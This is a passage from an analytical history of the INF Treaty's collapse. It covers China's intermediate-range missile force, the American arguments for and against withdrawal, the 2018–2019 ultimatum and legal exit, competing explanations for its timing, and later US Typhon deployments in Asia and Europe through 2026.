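While the United States and Russia argued over the 9M729, China was openly deploying the class of missile that both had promised to give up. China had never joined the treaty, so this was not a violation. Some American officers and officials considered the Chinese missiles at least as serious a problem as the Russian violation, and Russia could not have solved that problem even by scrapping every 9M729.

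Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, made the complaint to both houses of Congress in April 2017. In written testimony for the hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Military Assessment of the Security Challenges in the Indo-Asia-Pacific Region* (2017), he put China's force at more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, about 95 percent of which would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. The next day Senator Tom Cotton asked him how many missiles of that range he had. "I have none, sir," Harris replied, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *United States Pacific Command and United States Forces Korea* (2017). He also said Americans could not "legitimately" criticise China for ignoring a treaty it had not signed.

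The Department of Defense (2018) gave estimates by type in that year's report to Congress on the Chinese military:

| Type of land-based missile | Number | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter-range ballistic (CSS-6, CSS-7, CSS-11) | 1,000–1,200 | 300–1,000 km |
| Medium-range ballistic (mainly the DF-21 family) | 200–300 | over 1,500 km |
| DF-26 ballistic | 16–30 | over 3,000 km |
| Cruise (CJ-10) | 200–300 | over 1,500 km |

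These add up to between 1,416 and 1,830 missiles. China also had 75 to 100 intercontinental missiles, so the types in the table made up about 95 percent of its land-based force, the same share that Harris gave. The total is somewhat below his 2,000, perhaps because he used a different count.

The 95 percent depends heavily on the first row. The CSS-7 has a range of only 300 to 600 km, so some of those missiles might have been legal, although the treaty banned a whole type if any missile of that type was banned, which could have covered them too. A more useful figure for judging the threat to American bases is the number of Chinese missiles that could fly 1,000 km or more, which *Nuclear arms control in a post-INF Treaty period* (Tosaki, 2019) puts at about 400 to 600. Most of the rest could reach Taiwan, and the longer-ranged among them could reach the American bases on Okinawa, but not Tokyo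 or Guam.

### What the missiles were for

Taiwan remained the Chinese military's main "strategic direction", in the Pentagon's phrase, and in 2015 the leadership had told the armed forces to prepare for local wars fought largely at sea. In a war over Taiwan, China would face the island's own forces and probably American ships and aircraft. Tong Zhao, then a Beijing-based researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty* (2018) that Beijing regards its regional missiles as a way to counter American power near its coast and deter foreign intervention. Tosaki adds that the missiles would be useful in any conflict in South Asia and as insurance against a future quarrel with Russia.

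The DF-21D, which the Pentagon calls the CSS-5 Mod 5, was designed to hit ships, including aircraft carriers. An ordinary ballistic missile is unsuited to hitting a moving ship because it flies to a point chosen before launch. A flight of 1,500 km takes roughly ten minutes, during which a carrier moving at 30 knots covers about 9 km. China therefore needed satellites, aircraft or long-range radars to find and track the ship, and a warhead that could search for the ship and steer towards it on the way down. If this worked, a carrier would have to stay some 1,500 km from the Chinese coast or risk being hit. From that distance its fighters could not reach the coast and return without refuelling in the air.

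The DF-26, which China first fielded in 2016, extended the threat to Guam, the American island territory with large air and naval bases. The Pentagon said it could strike land targets with conventional or nuclear warheads and ships with conventional ones. An American commander who saw one launch would not know which kind of warhead it carried. Tosaki suggests that Japan ask China to make its nuclear and conventional missiles distinguishable and to keep the nuclear ones out of range of Japan.

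Tosaki also notes that nearly all of China's missiles in this class could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Most must have carried conventional warheads, because SIPRI estimated China's entire nuclear stockpile in 2018 at about 280 warheads, some of which were for its intercontinental missiles. Conventional missiles were also more useful, because China could fire them at runways, ports and ships without starting a nuclear war, which it could expect to lose against the far larger American arsenal. They made up for weaknesses in China's air force and navy. The Pentagon counted about 600 modern fighters among the country's 2,000 combat aircraft, and China's one working aircraft carrier was much less capable than an American one.

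### The case for leaving

John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, described the agreement in October 2018 as "a bilateral treaty in a multipolar ballistic missile world". Harris had made much the same argument to the Senate eighteen months earlier. He said the treaty dated from a world of two superpowers and now theoretically bound two countries, one of which violated it "without being held to account". Among the countries free to ignore it, he was most concerned about China and Iran. Cotton suggested that the United States was the only country in the world that unilaterally refused to build such missiles, and Harris agreed. That was an exaggeration, since most other countries had no such missiles either and the treaty also bound Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, though those three did not have to plan for a war with China.

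American commanders wanted these missiles on land because the United States had few places in the region to fight from. Its aircraft there depended on a few large bases whose locations were well known. A destroyer cost nearly $2 billion and had to return to port to reload. A truck with a few cruise missiles cost far less, could hide under trees or in a shed, and could reload from another truck. Supporters of leaving the treaty imagined dozens of these launchers on islands in the western Pacific, so that China would have to find and attack the launchers as well as the bases.

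An invented example shows how this could affect Chinese planning. Suppose China needed 30 missiles to disable each of five large bases, or 150 in all. The United States then adds 40 launch trucks, each of which might be in any of ten hiding places. If Chinese forces cannot find the trucks, they need 400 more missiles, one for each hiding place, to be sure of destroying them all. That is about as many missiles as China had with a range over 1,000 km. But if drones or satellites can find the trucks, 40 accurate missiles might be enough. The argument therefore depended on the trucks staying hidden, which would be harder on a small island with few roads than it had been for the SS-20 crews in Siberia.

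Some American analysts wanted to go further and aim the missiles at China's interior. According to Zhao, they hoped this would force Beijing to spend heavily on defending its homeland, leaving less for offensive weapons. This is a reasonable expectation, but China could also respond by building more missiles.

Peter Brookes, a fellow at the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, made both complaints in a speech to NATO parliamentarians in November 2018. He thought that ignoring the Russian violation would create a "moral hazard" by rewarding bad behaviour, and that ignoring China's missiles could weaken deterrence in the Pacific. He did not think leaving would set off an arms race with Russia, because low energy prices, sanctions and a weak economy would make one hard for Russia to afford. His judgement about Russia's finances was reasonable, but Russia already had the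 9M729, so deploying more would cost it much less than starting a new programme would cost the United States.

Harris told Cotton that he would "never advocate" unilateral withdrawal, because of the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons. But he agreed that the United States could not accept the status quo, and said it should look at renegotiating the treaty. In 2018, according to Asia Times, he told the House Armed Services Committee that the treaty was "self-limiting". Supporters of withdrawal often quoted his figures, but he had offered them as an argument for changing the treaty.

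### The case for staying

The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Paul Selva, was the most senior officer to give Congress a different view. In written answers for the record of a House hearing on 8 March 2017, he said the treaty did not prevent the United States from meeting any of its military requirements. The country needed to be able to hit targets at the ranges the treaty covered, he wrote, but it did not have to do so from land. At the hearing, he had said he wanted to find ways to bring Russia back into compliance.

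Harris's testimony supports Selva on this point. A few minutes before he told Cotton that he had no missiles in the banned range, he mentioned to another senator that the USS Michigan was in the South Korean port of Busan. The Michigan is a guided-missile submarine that carries up to 154 Tomahawks, which fly well over 1,000 km. His "none" was correct for land-based missiles, but a listener could easily have taken it to mean that the United States had no way of hitting China at those distances.

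Selva and Harris did not really contradict each other. Selva addressed whether American forces could hit the targets, while supporters of land-based missiles asked what hitting them would cost and how many launchers would survive the first days of a war. Submarines are even harder to find than truck-mounted launchers, but the navy had only four like the Michigan. Bombers can reload quickly, but they need runways. Land-based missiles were quite possibly unnecessary for hitting the targets but still worth buying.

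The treaty also prohibited less than participants in the debate sometimes implied, because it allowed land-based missiles with a range below 500 km. A launcher on Okinawa with a 480 km anti-ship missile could have covered the whole Miyako Strait, the gap of about 250 km through which Chinese warships enter the Pacific. It could not have hit the Chinese mainland, which is more than 600 km away. The treaty therefore mainly denied the United States the ability to strike mainland China from land, and such strikes would also be the most likely to widen a war.

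To do that from land, the Americans would need somewhere to put the launchers. Guam is American territory but about 3,000 km from the Chinese coast, so missiles there would have to be large and expensive, in the same class as the DF-26. Cheaper missiles would have to go on the territory of an ally such as Japan, South Korea or the Philippines, and by the end of 2018 no ally had publicly agreed to take them. South Korea had recently accepted an American missile-defence battery, THAAD, to protect itself against North Korea, and China had retaliated with what Senator John McCain, at the Harris hearing, called "economic and cyber means". Harris told the senators that the battery posed no threat to China. An ally that hosted missiles aimed at Chinese airfields could expect stronger retaliation.

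Zhao expected the new missiles to start an arms race that neither country would win. Chinese strategists feared that even conventionally armed American missiles could destroy much of China's small nuclear force on the ground, and this fear would push Beijing to build a bigger one. He also expected China to invest more in new missile technology and countermeasures, leaving the United States facing more Chinese weapons than when it left the treaty. China had built its missiles while the United States had none on land, so American restraint had not prevented the build-up, but China might have built faster with American missiles nearby.

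The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the INF Treaty* objected to mixing the problem of China with the problem of Russia. It argued that the treaty's one purpose was to keep the nuclear balance stable between the two countries that owned more than 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. It also argued that China's nuclear forces did not threaten the balance in Asia, which heavily favoured the United States, and that China's conventional missiles were a poor reason to give up stability with Russia. This is too narrow a view of the treaty, which also banned conventional missiles, but the paper is right about the harm of leaving. Russia could deploy the 9M729 in any numbers without breaking a treaty, while the United States would be allowed to build missiles that it had no obvious place to put.

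### Why Beijing wanted the treaty kept but would not join

China opposed both the American withdrawal and joining the treaty itself. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Geng Shuang, said the treaty played a big role in keeping the global balance stable and urged the two parties to settle their differences through talks, according to Liu's South China Morning Post report, *Why China won’t sign up to save a cold war nuclear missile*. Geng also said in February 2019 that China opposed making the treaty multilateral, which would raise "complex issues" in the political, military and legal fields. Later that month, at the Munich Security Conference, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, asked China to take part. Yang Jiechi, a senior Chinese official, refused, saying that China developed its missiles "strictly according to its defensive needs" and threatened nobody.

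The two positions were consistent. The treaty kept American land-based missiles away from China's coast and, at least on paper, Russian ones away from its northern border, and it placed no limits on China. China had itself wanted the ban to be worldwide in 1987. Joining would have meant destroying nearly all its land-based missiles, while the United States would have had none to destroy in exchange. On the Pentagon's estimates, China would have had to destroy between 1,416 and 1,830 missiles, about half to two-thirds of the number that the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed between them.

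Chinese officials and scholars gave other reasons. Retired general Yao Yunzhu pointed out that the treaty did not cover the sea- and air-launched weapons that Russia and the United States had. China had such weapons too, including a bomber that could carry six cruise missiles within range of Guam, but it relied on land-based missiles much more than the United States did. Beijing's standing position was that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should make deep cuts first, and that others could join disarmament talks when conditions were ripe. Shen Dingli, a Chinese scholar whom Tosaki quotes, thought the Americans wanted to stop others from building missiles to preserve their own dominance in the region. He asked whether the United States would accept limits on any of its own weapons.

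Yang's claim that the missiles were defensive is hard to accept as it stands, since China could use the same missiles to open a war over Taiwan or strike Japan. Yao's objection is much stronger, because China would have agreed to give up its best weapons while its likely opponent kept its own.

Zhao also reports a common view in Beijing that the big powers only paid lip service to arms control, and that both Russia and the United States had long been secretly preparing a way out of the INF Treaty. The 9M729 supported the suspicion about Russia, and Washington's interest in new land-based missiles gave some support to the suspicion about the United States.

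### Changing the treaty instead of ending it

People who accepted the complaint about China but did not want to lose the treaty had several ways of changing it to consider.

**Limiting the ban to Europe** would have let the United States put missiles in Asia while keeping them out of Europe. On paper, it also met Ivanov's complaint of 2007. But it would have revived the formula that Japan had opposed in the 1980s. Crews could have moved their launchers back into Europe, and a missile with a range of 2,500 km could have reached the Baltic states from just east of the Urals. Russia would also have had to remove the 9M729 from its European territory while it was still denying that the missile broke the treaty. There is no public sign that Washington ever formally proposed such an amendment to Moscow.

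Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz, two political scientists, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2018 that the INF Treaty might have had a better chance if it had allowed each country a limited number of missiles. They thought a total ban of unlimited duration had left both countries no room to adjust when the world changed. They admitted that a ban is much easier to verify, but believed that better satellites had made limits easier to check. Satellites would have struggled to identify the 9M729, which closely resembles the legal 9M728, and counting missiles kept in sheds and canisters would have required something like the inspections that ended in 2001. A limit would also have rewarded Russia for cheating, and Russia could not have counted the 9M729 under it without admitting that the missile's range was covered by the treaty.

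Blair and Schwartz also proposed banning only nuclear missiles. That would have allowed the United States to build the conventional missiles it wanted in Asia, and might have persuaded Russia to do without nuclear ones. But the same missile can often carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, as the DF-26 can, and satellite images don't show which type is inside.

**Bringing China in.** In October 2018 Trump said that the United States would develop the missiles unless Russia and China both came to it and proposed that nobody should. In December he wrote that he was certain he would one day discuss a halt to the arms race with Xi Jinping and Putin. No other state had taken up the American and Russian appeal of 2007, and China now had more to give up than it had then. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, whom Tosaki quotes, said that a serious American effort would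 have involved asking Chinese officials what they might want in return for one of their most valuable weapons, and he saw no sign that anyone had ever asked. The United States could most obviously have offered to limit its own sea- and air-launched missiles, but in Selva's view those missiles made land-based ones unnecessary.

Tosaki thought numerical limits were not achievable for now, because too many countries had such missiles for too many different reasons. India's were aimed at China as well as Pakistan, and Israel, Iran and Saudi Arabia had their own. He proposed starting with openness about the number, range, location and purpose of the missiles in Northeast Asia. China, for example, would disclose more about its missiles, and Japan more about its missile defences. He also thought China might become more willing to negotiate as it grew stronger, because it would no longer fear that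 an agreement would lock in an American and Russian lead.

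## The withdrawal of 2018–2019 and the rival accounts of its cause

None of these ideas had been raised in negotiations when Trump announced that he was leaving the treaty. On 20 October 2018, as he was about to board his plane after a campaign rally in Elko, Nevada, a reporter asked him whether John Bolton was going to Moscow to pull out of the treaty. According to the White House transcript, Trump replied that Russia had been violating the agreement for years, that he did not know why Obama had not pulled out, and that "we're going to terminate the agreement". He first mentioned China a few minutes later, when a reporter asked whether he meant to build and deploy the banned missiles. He said he would have to, and that it was unacceptable for the United States to obey the agreement "if Russia is doing it and if China is doing it".

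The decision seems to have come quickly. Ten months earlier, the State Department had committed itself to saving the treaty. Reif (2018), in *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty*, called the decision sudden and saw Bolton's influence in it. In *Pulling Out of the INF*, a podcast recorded while Bolton was in Moscow, Lewis and Stein (2018) noted that Washington had not yet given formal notice, and Lewis presumed that no cabinet-level meeting had preceded the decision.

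Bolton told reporters in Moscow on 23 October that the treaty was "outmoded, being violated, and being ignored by other countries". He compared the decision with the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russia's Security Council said after the talks that it was ready to work with the United States on both sides' grievances. Putin warned that countries hosting new American missiles would expose their territory to a counterstrike.

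American allies were unhappy about the planned withdrawal. The European Union asked Washington to consider the consequences for its own security and everyone else's. Japan's chief cabinet secretary called a withdrawal "undesirable", although new American missiles in Asia would have helped to defend Japan. Republicans in Congress were divided. Bob Corker, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, feared a "huge mistake", while Lindsey Graham thought it "absolutely the right move". Congress could refuse to fund new missiles, but it could not stop the president from giving notice of withdrawal.

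### The sixty-day ultimatum

*US to Begin INF Treaty Pullout Next Month* (Borger, 2019) reports that Angela Merkel asked for more time and that the administration agreed to wait two months. On 4 December, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared at NATO's headquarters that Russia was in material breach, the legal term for a violation serious enough to release the other side. Unless Russia returned to compliance within 60 days, the United States would suspend its own obligations and begin the six-month withdrawal. It would not test, produce or deploy banned missiles in the meantime.

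NATO's foreign ministers backed him the same day. In the *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*, published by the UK government, they "strongly support" the finding of a material breach and conclude that the 9M729 violates the treaty. They do not endorse an American withdrawal or mention China. They write that a treaty obeyed by everyone except Russia is not sustainable, and that it is "now up to Russia" to preserve it. The statement gave the Europeans a delay and the Americans the joint accusation they had sought for years.

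Ryabkov told the newspaper Kommersant that it was pointless to talk to Russia "in a language of blackmail", according to a translation by MEMRI, a group that monitors foreign media. Putin said that if the United States developed such missiles, Russia would too.

On 6 December Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said Russia could comply by getting rid of the missile, getting rid of the launcher, or verifiably changing the system so that it did not exceed the permitted range (Reuters, *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty*, 2018). By mid-January she would accept only destruction.

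### The Geneva offer

Thompson met Ryabkov in Geneva on 15 January 2019. According to press reports summarised by the Congressional Research Service, the Russians offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly beyond the legal limit, in return for an American demonstration that the Mk-41 launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles of the banned range. By Thompson's account in Seapower's *Russian Missile System Deployments Jeopardize U.S. Commitment to INF Treaty*, the Russians also acknowledged fielding the missile but denied that it flew beyond that limit.

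The Americans rejected the exchange. They gave the Russians documents about the Romanian launchers but did not agree to a demonstration. They insisted that Russia verifiably destroy every 9M729, along with its launchers and supporting equipment. "To see the missile does not confirm that distance that missile can travel," Thompson told reporters.

She was right about that, since the dispute depended on the fuel inside the missile. The Americans also said they had already tracked the missile on long flights, so a Russian demonstration that it could not fly that far would not have changed their minds. Because the treaty's rules on missile types covered even altered copies, changing the missile, as Thompson suggested in December, would not have been enough. That may be why she dropped the suggestion, though American officials did not publicly explain why.

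Destruction would also have been easier to check than a promise about range, much as a total ban was easier to check than a limit in 1987. Inspectors would still have needed to make some visits, and Ryabkov later complained that the Americans had demanded future inspections as well.

Complying with the treaty might have required Russia to give up more than the 9M729. Topychkanov and Davis, in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, report a suggestion that the missile could use the launcher of the Iskander-M. Russia's army depends on that launcher for short-range missiles that the treaty allowed. If Russia had fired the 9M729 from it, it would have had to destroy those launchers too.

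Lavrov said the Americans had arrived with an ultimatum. That was true, but the Russian offer also took for granted the point in dispute. The Americans had come to discuss how to end a violation whose existence the Russians wanted to debate.

Washington could still have accepted the offer as a test. Stanford FSI's *Is there a glimmer of hope for the INF treaty?*, a commentary written during the 60 days, argued for answering Russia's questions about the Mk-41 if that might resolve the dispute over the 9M729. At worst, American officials could have shown that Moscow was not serious. Talks could have continued without moving the deadline, so Russia would have gained no extra time. Alexandra Bell, a former State Department official, told Borger that an exhibition was "not enough, but it is something". The main objection is that a swap would have equated a missile that the United States said it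 had watched break the treaty with a launcher that had never fired one. That seems a small drawback. An American team could have asked to see the fuel tank, and a refusal would have been useful evidence to show the allies. Public accounts do not make clear how much of the missile Russia was willing to open.

On 23 January the Russian defence ministry displayed a launcher and a canister to the press and foreign military attachés at Kubinka, outside Moscow. Topychkanov and Davis note that it is unclear whether either held a 9M729. American officials dismissed the event as public relations and stayed away, as did officials from most or all of the NATO allies (accounts differ). The display was less useful as evidence than the Geneva offer because the canister was closed and the experts best able to question it were absent.

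Two more meetings, at the NATO-Russia Council on 25 January and between Thompson and Ryabkov in Beijing on 31 January, achieved nothing.

### Suspension and withdrawal

On 2 February 2019 the United States immediately suspended its obligations under the treaty and separately gave notice that it would withdraw in six months.

The right to suspend came from the general law of treaties. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), a note published by the American Society of International Law, explains that under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. A breach is material if it violates a rule essential to the treaty's purpose, and the ban on possessing the missiles was plainly essential. The United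 States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, so the State Department cited customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

This right depended on whether Russia had broken the treaty. If it had not, the United States had no ground for suspending the treaty, and any American test of a banned missile before August 2019 would itself have been a violation. In December 2018 Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, argued that nobody could suspend the treaty at all. The treaty had no suspension clause, but the general rule exists for treaties that lack one. Putin's announcement on 2 February 2019 that Russia was suspending its participation too is hard to reconcile with Ryabkov's argument.

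The treaty also had more than two active parties after the Soviet Union broke up, and the rule for responding to a breach of such treaties is stricter. A state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. To suspend it altogether, a state must show that the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually consider that breaches of disarmament treaties meet this test, since no state can safely disarm while another secretly does not. The distinction made little practical difference here, because the United States was not worried about missiles from Belarus, Kazakhstan or Ukraine.

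Article XV let a party withdraw on its own judgement with six months' notice, whether or not the other had breached the treaty. The State Department cited only Russia's "continued noncompliance", although the clause would also have let it cite China's missiles.

Using both steps gave Washington more than either could alone. Suspension freed it from its obligations immediately, but Russia could dispute the grounds. Withdrawal took longer, but once it took effect on 2 August, the United States was free to build the missiles whether or not Russia had cheated. Article 60 also allowed Washington to end the treaty for breach, but the termination would then have rested on evidence it was unwilling to publish.

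### The last six months

NATO's position hardened with the notice. In NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply* (2019), issued on 1 February, the allies "fully support" the suspension and withdrawal, and warn that Russia will bear "sole responsibility" if it does not destroy the missiles. Trump said that the United States could not be the only country "unilaterally bound by this treaty". Putin promised a "symmetrical" response and approved work on a land-based, intermediate-range hypersonic missile, which would fly at more than five times the speed of sound, but said that Russia should not be drawn into an expensive arms race.

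The treaty was still formally in force, and the two governments kept meeting. Their most senior generals, Valery Gerasimov and Joseph Dunford, discussed it in Vienna on 4 March, the day Putin signed the order suspending Russian compliance. Pompeo held talks with Putin and Lavrov in Sochi in mid-May, and Thompson met Ryabkov again in Prague on 12 June. None of these meetings made progress. Nobody convened the Special Verification Commission in 2019, although any party could have. NATO's defence ministers said in late June that they were still focused on preserving the treaty.

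The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. (Ford's recollections mistakenly give September.) In its first report on the event, *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*, the Arms Control Association judged that neither government had made a serious effort to save the treaty after Trump's announcement. Neither side moved from its January position in the later meetings, which supports that judgement. On 5 August, in *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov’s opening remarks*, Ryabkov (2019) said that the United States was "entirely to blame" and that it was wrong to say Russia had withdrawn too. He also said that Russia had never hidden the 9M729, although Moscow did not acknowledge the missile until December 2017.

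### Testing the explanations against the dates

Any explanation of the exit has to account for its timing. The United States stayed in the treaty after accusing Russia of a violation in 2014, after learning of the deployment, and after Harris told Congress about China's missiles in April 2017. In December 2017 the administration announced a plan to preserve the treaty, and ten months later it decided to leave.

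The American government said it withdrew because Russia had violated the treaty. A White House fact sheet of 1 February 2019 cited nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings that had failed to change Russia's behaviour. According to Pentagon coverage of the final withdrawal, the defence secretary, Mark Esper, gave the same reason. The violation had also got worse. Russia was testing the missile in 2014 and had equipped several battalions with it by December 2018, according to Pompeo. A government could reasonably tolerate tests but not a growing force. But the administration already knew about the deployment when it adopted its plan, and it gave that plan little time. Reif found it unclear which parts of the plan the administration had carried out, or whether it had ever made Moscow a diplomatic proposal.

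The United States would probably have stayed in the treaty if Russia had obeyed it. The diplomats who spoke to Borger said that the State and Defense departments opposed leaving even after the violation, and NATO's governments seem unlikely to have accepted an exit without one. The best reason for doubt is that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a precedent Bolton cited, without accusing Russia of a breach.

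China explains the timing of the withdrawal less well, because its force had grown for two decades without any American government treating it as a reason to leave. Officials did value the freedom to respond to it. *U.S. to Suspend Obligations Under 1987 Nuclear Treaty With Russia* (Gordon and McBride, 2019) cites current and former officials who said that the withdrawal set up the development of missiles to counter China. Pranay Vaddi of the Carnegie Endowment thought that by naming China as a key reason, the administration had abandoned Europe to the 9M729 (*Statement on the INF Treaty*, issued with his colleague George Perkovich, 2019).

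The ultimatum is the most useful evidence on China's role in the withdrawal. Washington offered to stay in the treaty if Russia destroyed one type of missile, which would have left China's force intact and the United States still barred from building similar missiles. Either the administration could have accepted that outcome, in which case China was not decisive, or it made the offer expecting Russia to refuse. Ford writes that by February it was "quite clear" that Russia would not change course. The withdrawal notice did not mention China, but this proves little by comparison, because a notice about Russian cheating kept the support of the NATO allies, who would have found one about missiles in Asia much harder to back.

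A third explanation attributes the decision to the administration's dislike of arms control. It fits October 2018 best, because the main change since the previous December was in personnel. Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* notes that he had argued for leaving in a 2014 article with John Yoo, a law professor who had served in the Bush administration. The article also called for new land-based missiles, which Bolton and other supporters of leaving wanted for use against China as well as Russia. The diplomats Borger cited said that Bolton persuaded Trump despite resistance from the State and Defense departments and the European allies.

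"Hostile to arms control" does not describe the whole administration, though, since senior officials had publicly defended the treaty less than a year earlier. Accounts from unnamed diplomats are also weak evidence of who persuaded whom, and other people were moving towards withdrawal too. The defence secretary, James Mattis, called the situation "untenable" in October, before a NATO meeting, and said the United States would need to match Russia's missiles if it did not comply. Ford, who worked on the policy, describes a gradual movement towards leaving.

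Congress had been preparing for a possible withdrawal since at least 2014, when the House passed language calling Russia's violation a material breach. In 2017 the House passed a provision that could have ended the ban's force in American law. Neither measure was in the final bills. The defence act of August 2018 required the president to tell Congress whether Russia was in material breach and whether the ban still bound the United States. It also stated Congress's view that the country was legally entitled to suspend the treaty. So Bolton probably hastened a decision that others were already considering, and he may have turned a threat meant to change Russia's behaviour into a withdrawal.

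Some American specialists thought that Moscow wanted to leave the treaty but hoped Washington would leave first. Rademaker warned Congress in July 2014 that Russia might welcome an American withdrawal, and advised making sure that "they alone pay the political and diplomatic price". Russian ministers had complained about the treaty since 2005, and after it ended Ryabkov quickly put all the blame on Washington. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment thought Russia deserved most of the blame but had "played its hand skillfully", so that the United States would attract most of the criticism.

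The weakness in this theory is that Russia was better off in 2018 with the treaty than without it, since the treaty still kept the United States from testing a competitor to the 9M729. Moscow's conduct fits a government that was content with a broken treaty and unwilling to make concessions to repair it. Russia gave up almost nothing by staging the display at Kubinka, which would have been as useful for keeping the Americans in the treaty as for blaming them when they left. At least within NATO, the United States did not get the blame that Rademaker had feared. Two weeks after the notice, Merkel called the treaty's end "unavoidable" after years of Russian violations. The 60 days that the allies had asked for probably helped by letting European governments say that Russia had had a last chance.

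Anderson and Nelson blame the treaty's design as well as Russia's conduct. The treaty let inspections lapse and had no regular review or procedure for updating the ban as other countries built missiles. They contrast it with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which members review every five years. They also fault the United States for waiting until late 2016 to convene the Special Verification Commission, which the treaty already provided for.

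The treaty's design was the same in 2014 as in 2018, so it cannot explain why the withdrawal came when it did. The design probably mattered more in 2005–2007, when Russia was asking for a way out and had not yet flown the missile. A review conference then would have given Moscow a regular place to seek an exception, though it would not have guaranteed the treaty's survival. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had a review every five years. By 2014 the parties were arguing about whether a missile had flown too far, and a review conference would not have settled that.

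### What the archives could settle

The dates support a combined explanation. Russia's violation made it politically possible for the United States to leave, and Bolton's arrival best explains why it left when it did. China gave American officials a reason to want to be free of the treaty's limits. Russia's low regard for the treaty explains why it would not give up the missile to save it. It is still unclear how much China mattered, and whether Bolton changed the outcome or only the timing.

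The most useful American records would be those of the National Security Council from April to October 2018. A decision memorandum would show whether officials argued mainly from Europe or from Asia, and what the State and Defense departments said against leaving. If none exists, that would support the view that Bolton and Trump settled the matter between them. Pentagon studies of missile options from the same months would show where planners meant to put the new weapons. Records from Trump's first term became open to freedom-of-information requests in January 2026, but the government can keep classified ones closed for much longer.

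Thompson's negotiating instructions for Geneva would show whether she had authority to accept anything short of the missile's destruction. If she did not, the ultimatum was probably a step towards leaving the treaty, and China could have mattered more to the US decision than the notice suggests. The Russian record of the same meeting would show how much of the missile Ryabkov could have let the Americans examine.

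The most important Russian files are older. The order to develop the 9M729 would show whether Moscow chose the missile before or after its 2007 appeal failed. Records of the Russian Security Council's discussions after July 2014 would show whether anyone there proposed giving up the missile, and what members expected the United States to do if Russia refused.

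## Missiles and diplomacy since the treaty ended, 2019–2026

On 18 August 2019 the United States tested a version of the Tomahawk missile that the treaty had banned until that month. It flew more than 500 km from a launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California, and hit its target. In December the Pentagon fired a ballistic missile from land in California, and it also flew more than 500 km.

The Pentagon confirmed that the launcher used in the August test was an Mk-41, the type Russia had complained about at Deveselu in Romania. A spokesman added that the Romanian system was different and could not fire a Tomahawk. Putin answered that the Americans would only have to change the software.

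The test supported Russia's practical complaint about the launcher but not its legal charge. If the treaty had still been in force, though, its rules on launcher types would also have called the Romanian site's compliance into question. Washington would have had to argue that the launchers there were a separate type because of software and wiring that outsiders could not see.

### American launchers in Asia

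The US Army later built the Mk-41 into a weapon called Typhon. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Typhon Mid-Range Capability (MRC) System* (2026) explains that the army is getting longer-range weapons partly by adapting sea- and air-launched missiles to fire from the ground. According to Janes, Typhon can fire the Tomahawk or the SM-6, a naval air-defence missile that can also hit ships. A battery has four launchers with four missiles each.

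The United States first sent a Typhon abroad in April 2024, to northern Luzon in the Philippines, and kept it there after the exercise it was sent for. Northern Luzon is roughly 700 km from the Chinese mainland, well within a Tomahawk's range. In January 2025 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. offered to send the Typhon back if China stopped claiming Philippine territory and harassing Filipino fishermen. China did neither, and the United States now plans to send more missile systems (Gomez, 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*). In July 2025 an American unit in Australia sank a target at sea with an SM-6 fired from a Typhon, the first time the army had fired the system outside the continental United States.

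Japan has been more cautious. It let the Americans bring a Typhon to the Iwakuni base for an exercise in September 2025, which drew a complaint from China (Chavez, 2025, *China bristles at US Army’s Typhon missile launcher in Japan*). The system returned in the summer of 2026 for more exercises, this time at Kanoya, on the southern island of Kyushu. Russia sent Tokyo a protest note on 3 September, and China sent one too, calling the deployment a sign of Japan's "accelerated remilitarization", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026, *Japan’s deployment of Typhon missile system another example of Japan’s accelerated remilitarization*).

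The American and Japanese governments decided to move the Typhon missile system around mid-October to storage at Kadena, the American air base on Okinawa, instead of sending it home. Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said it would not be there permanently and that no unit would be stationed there to operate it, according to Japan Today's *U.S. Typhon missile system to be stored at Okinawa air base*. Kadena's mayor still called the plan "totally unacceptable".

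Calling a deployment temporary has evidently made it easier for allies to accept, but it has a military drawback. The launchers were meant to be hard to find, and one stored at a well-known air base is easy to find until a crew flies in and drives it away.

### The plan for Germany

In July 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would station a unit with Typhons in Germany as a stopgap until European countries had long-range missiles of their own. The Trump administration effectively shelved the plan in the spring of 2026, when it moved to withdraw about 5,000 troops, according to *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (Höller, 2026). The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said this reopened a gap in Germany's defences and that his government had "ideas, but no solution yet".

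There are two explanations for the decision. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in May that the wars in Iran and Ukraine had depleted American stocks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US approves sale of Tomahawk missiles to Germany*. The German broadcaster ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) cited a press report that Pentagon officials were worried about provoking Russia.

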